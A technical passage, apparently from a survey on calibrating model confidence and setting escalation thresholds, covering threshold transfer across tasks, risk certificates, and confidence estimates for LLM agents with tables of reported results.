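With several classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by top probability, because the scaled top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. At T = 2, their top probabilities become 0.53 and 0.45, so the first case now ranks higher.

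When recalibration maps different confidence levels to the same value, there are fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to about five, and in the worst cases to one. With only one level, the system must either act on every case or escalate them all.

Multicalibration can change which cases a model hands over. The mail filter from the first section gives invoices and complaints the same confidence of 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.75 it would handle both. After correction within each group, it would hand over the complaints. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) connects multicalibration to predicting a model's own errors. If a second model can predict those errors better than the confidence does, the ranking of cases by confidence can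 still be improved.

They also measured how far image classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left this gap almost unchanged, while averaging five networks reduced it the most. The gap widened with more severe image corruptions. Shift can therefore damage the ranking as well as the calibration, and an ordinary recalibration map can correct only the calibration.

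### Reusing a threshold on another task

Shen chose thresholds that limited risk to at most 20% on school science questions, then reused them on TruthfulQA. The overshoot below is the risk on TruthfulQA minus 20%, in percentage points. The last two columns use a temperature fitted separately for each task.

| Model | Coverage, raw | Overshoot, raw | Coverage, per-task temperature | Overshoot, per-task temperature |
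|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 10.8 | 100% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 29.6 | 97.9% | 29.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 30.6 | 0% | no cases |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 12.6 | 34.8% | 0.9 |

All five models exceeded the limit with the raw confidences. With the per-task temperature, Gemma3-12B nearly met the limit, but it answered only about a third of the questions. The temperature didn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.519. With a ranking that close to chance, the error rate is about the same above any threshold as below it.

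The way the thresholds were chosen is part of the problem. Shen's procedure picks the lowest threshold that meets the error limit. Qwen2.5-7B gets 88% of the science questions right, so it meets a 20% error limit without handing over any of them, and its threshold excludes almost nothing on either task. The same is true of Gemma3-12B on the science questions, so its improvement may be partly luck. A threshold of 0.8 would have been safer because, if the confidences are calibrated on the target, every case above it has at least an 80% chance of being right, whatever the task.

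Other transfers failed or brought no benefit. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a P(True) map fitted on TriviaQA made models answer too often on PopQA, and a map fitted on PopQA made them answer too rarely on TriviaQA. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the system could not answer any questions within its risk limit after a transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA. In other transfers, adding source labels to the target labels did no better than using the target labels alone.

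Thresholds can transfer between similar tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and reused them on FactScore, both of which test the factual accuracy of long answers. Risk on FactScore stayed broadly close to the target levels, especially the stricter ones, though the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on LongFact.

### Certifying the risk

A threshold that meets a risk limit on a sample may still exceed it on new cases. Shen therefore uses a certificate, which accepts a threshold only if the labelled data make a higher risk implausible:

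1. Take a labelled calibration set, here 200 questions, and list the candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the cases above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the risk at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, hand over every case.

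Testing many thresholds gives more chances for a lucky result, so Shen divides δ = 0.05 by the number of candidates.

Certifying a risk limit requires a minimum number of labels, even if the model makes no errors on them. With n labels and no errors, the condition is (1 − limit)ⁿ ≤ δ. For a single threshold with δ = 0.05, a 20% limit requires 14 labels, a 10% limit requires 29 and a 1% limit requires 299. This is why *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* could not certify a 10% risk with 25 target labels.

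At a 20% limit, the procedure certified only three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Coverage | Risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At 10%, it certified none. With 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold that accepted all 200 calibration questions could have at most eight errors (4%) to be certified. Even the most accurate combination had an error rate of about 8%, and its confidences didn't separate right from wrong answers well enough to find a subset with a much lower error rate.

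The certificate assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it no longer holds after a shift. Qwen2.5-7B's certificate for science questions does not cover TruthfulQA, where the model gets 31% of answers wrong. The random audits described in the last section can supply the new target labels needed after a shift.

### Thresholds when nobody can review

Some systems can't hand a case to a person, so they take a cautious default action instead, such as blocking a message. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests this setup with Jev, several similar models and some task-specific baselines on six datasets covering content moderation, security and document search. The score is the probability that a message is harmful or a document relevant. Risk is the share of allowed messages that are harmful, or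 of discarded documents that are relevant.

They compared three ways to set the threshold, with risk limits from 5% to 50%. The first treats the scores as accurate probabilities, so for a 15% limit it allows any message scoring below 0.15. The second picks the most useful threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data. The third uses a certificate like Shen's, with δ = 0.10.

| Method | Settings with a measurable risk | Share over the limit | Average excess, percentage points |
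|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Best on calibration data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Certified | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

The second method exceeds the limit about half the time because, like the few-shot recalibrator's unbiased curve, it leaves no safety margin. The certificate is much safer but often yields no acceptable threshold. At a 5% limit, it yielded one in only 10 of 47 model-dataset combinations.

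The same face-value threshold was too strict on some tasks and too loose on others. Jev's ECE was 0.034 on WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset, and 0.290 on SciDocs, a set of scientific documents. With risk limited to 15%, the face-value threshold on WildGuardMix gave a risk of 3.3% but allowed only 69% of harmless messages. The certified threshold allowed 97%, with a risk of 12.8%. On SciDocs, the face-value threshold gave a risk of 22.8%, above the limit. Messoudi and Mansar set thresholds separately for each dataset, so these results show how much a score's meaning varies between tasks but don't test the certificate under shift.

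### Better probabilities and worse decisions

A correction can bring confidences closer to a model's actual accuracy and still make decisions worse. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.5, so the system acts when confidence is above 0.5 and otherwise escalates. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, and 60% of its answers are right. A correction lowers the confidence to 0.45, which reduces the Brier score by 0.35² − 0.15² = 0.10. But 0.45 is below the threshold, so the system now sends every case to review, for a loss of 0.5 per case, when acting would have given an average loss of 0.4.

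*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reports a similar result for language models used as judges. The rule accepted a judge's score if it was at least 0.5, and each case below that incurred a loss of 0.5. A Platt map fitted on all the other domains pushed many scores below the threshold, so coverage fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

Handing over every case would have given a loss of 0.5, so even the raw scores were not worth acting on under this rule, and the correction increased the loss much further. The average was over 64 combinations of judge and domain, each with few items, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a lower Brier score is not enough reason to deploy a new map without also computing the decision loss on labelled target cases, including the loss from handing over every case.

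### Agents on new tasks

An agent takes many steps, such as searches and tool calls, before it gives an answer. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, predict whether an agent's answer is right using a logistic regression on up to 48 features of its token probabilities over the whole run. They fitted this calibrator on one task and applied it unchanged to others:

| Fitted on → tested on | ECE | ECE, fitted on target | AUROC | AUROC, fitted on target |
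|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |

On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, the transferred calibrator ranked answers as well as one fitted on the target, but its ECE was 16 times as high. Using a few target labels to lower all the confidences could probably remove most of that error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking also got worse, so recalibration alone would not be enough.

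On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, a calibrator fitted on seven datasets together had a lower ECE than one fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 versus 0.142). But the one fitted on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 versus 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 versus 0.647), so it would be the better choice for deciding which cases to hand over.

Some agents decide when to escalate without reporting a confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the confidence behind such decisions. They first told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often it escalated at each accuracy. They then withheld that information and measured the escalation rate again. Their estimate was the accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often.

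GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 points too low in some loan-approval conditions and up to 27 points too high in some toxic-comment detection conditions.

The models also applied very different thresholds. When given the likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at about 53% and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Telling a model that an error costs four times as much as a review should move its threshold to 75%. For Qwen3.5-9B, this instruction alone raised the share of correct decisions to act or escalate from 62% to 64%. Letting the model also reason at length first raised it to 79%.

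Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations raised this share to 100% on film recommendations, a task it had not trained on, but the prompt still included the likely accuracy. When the researchers removed that figure on two of the training tasks, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right at the same cost ratio of four.
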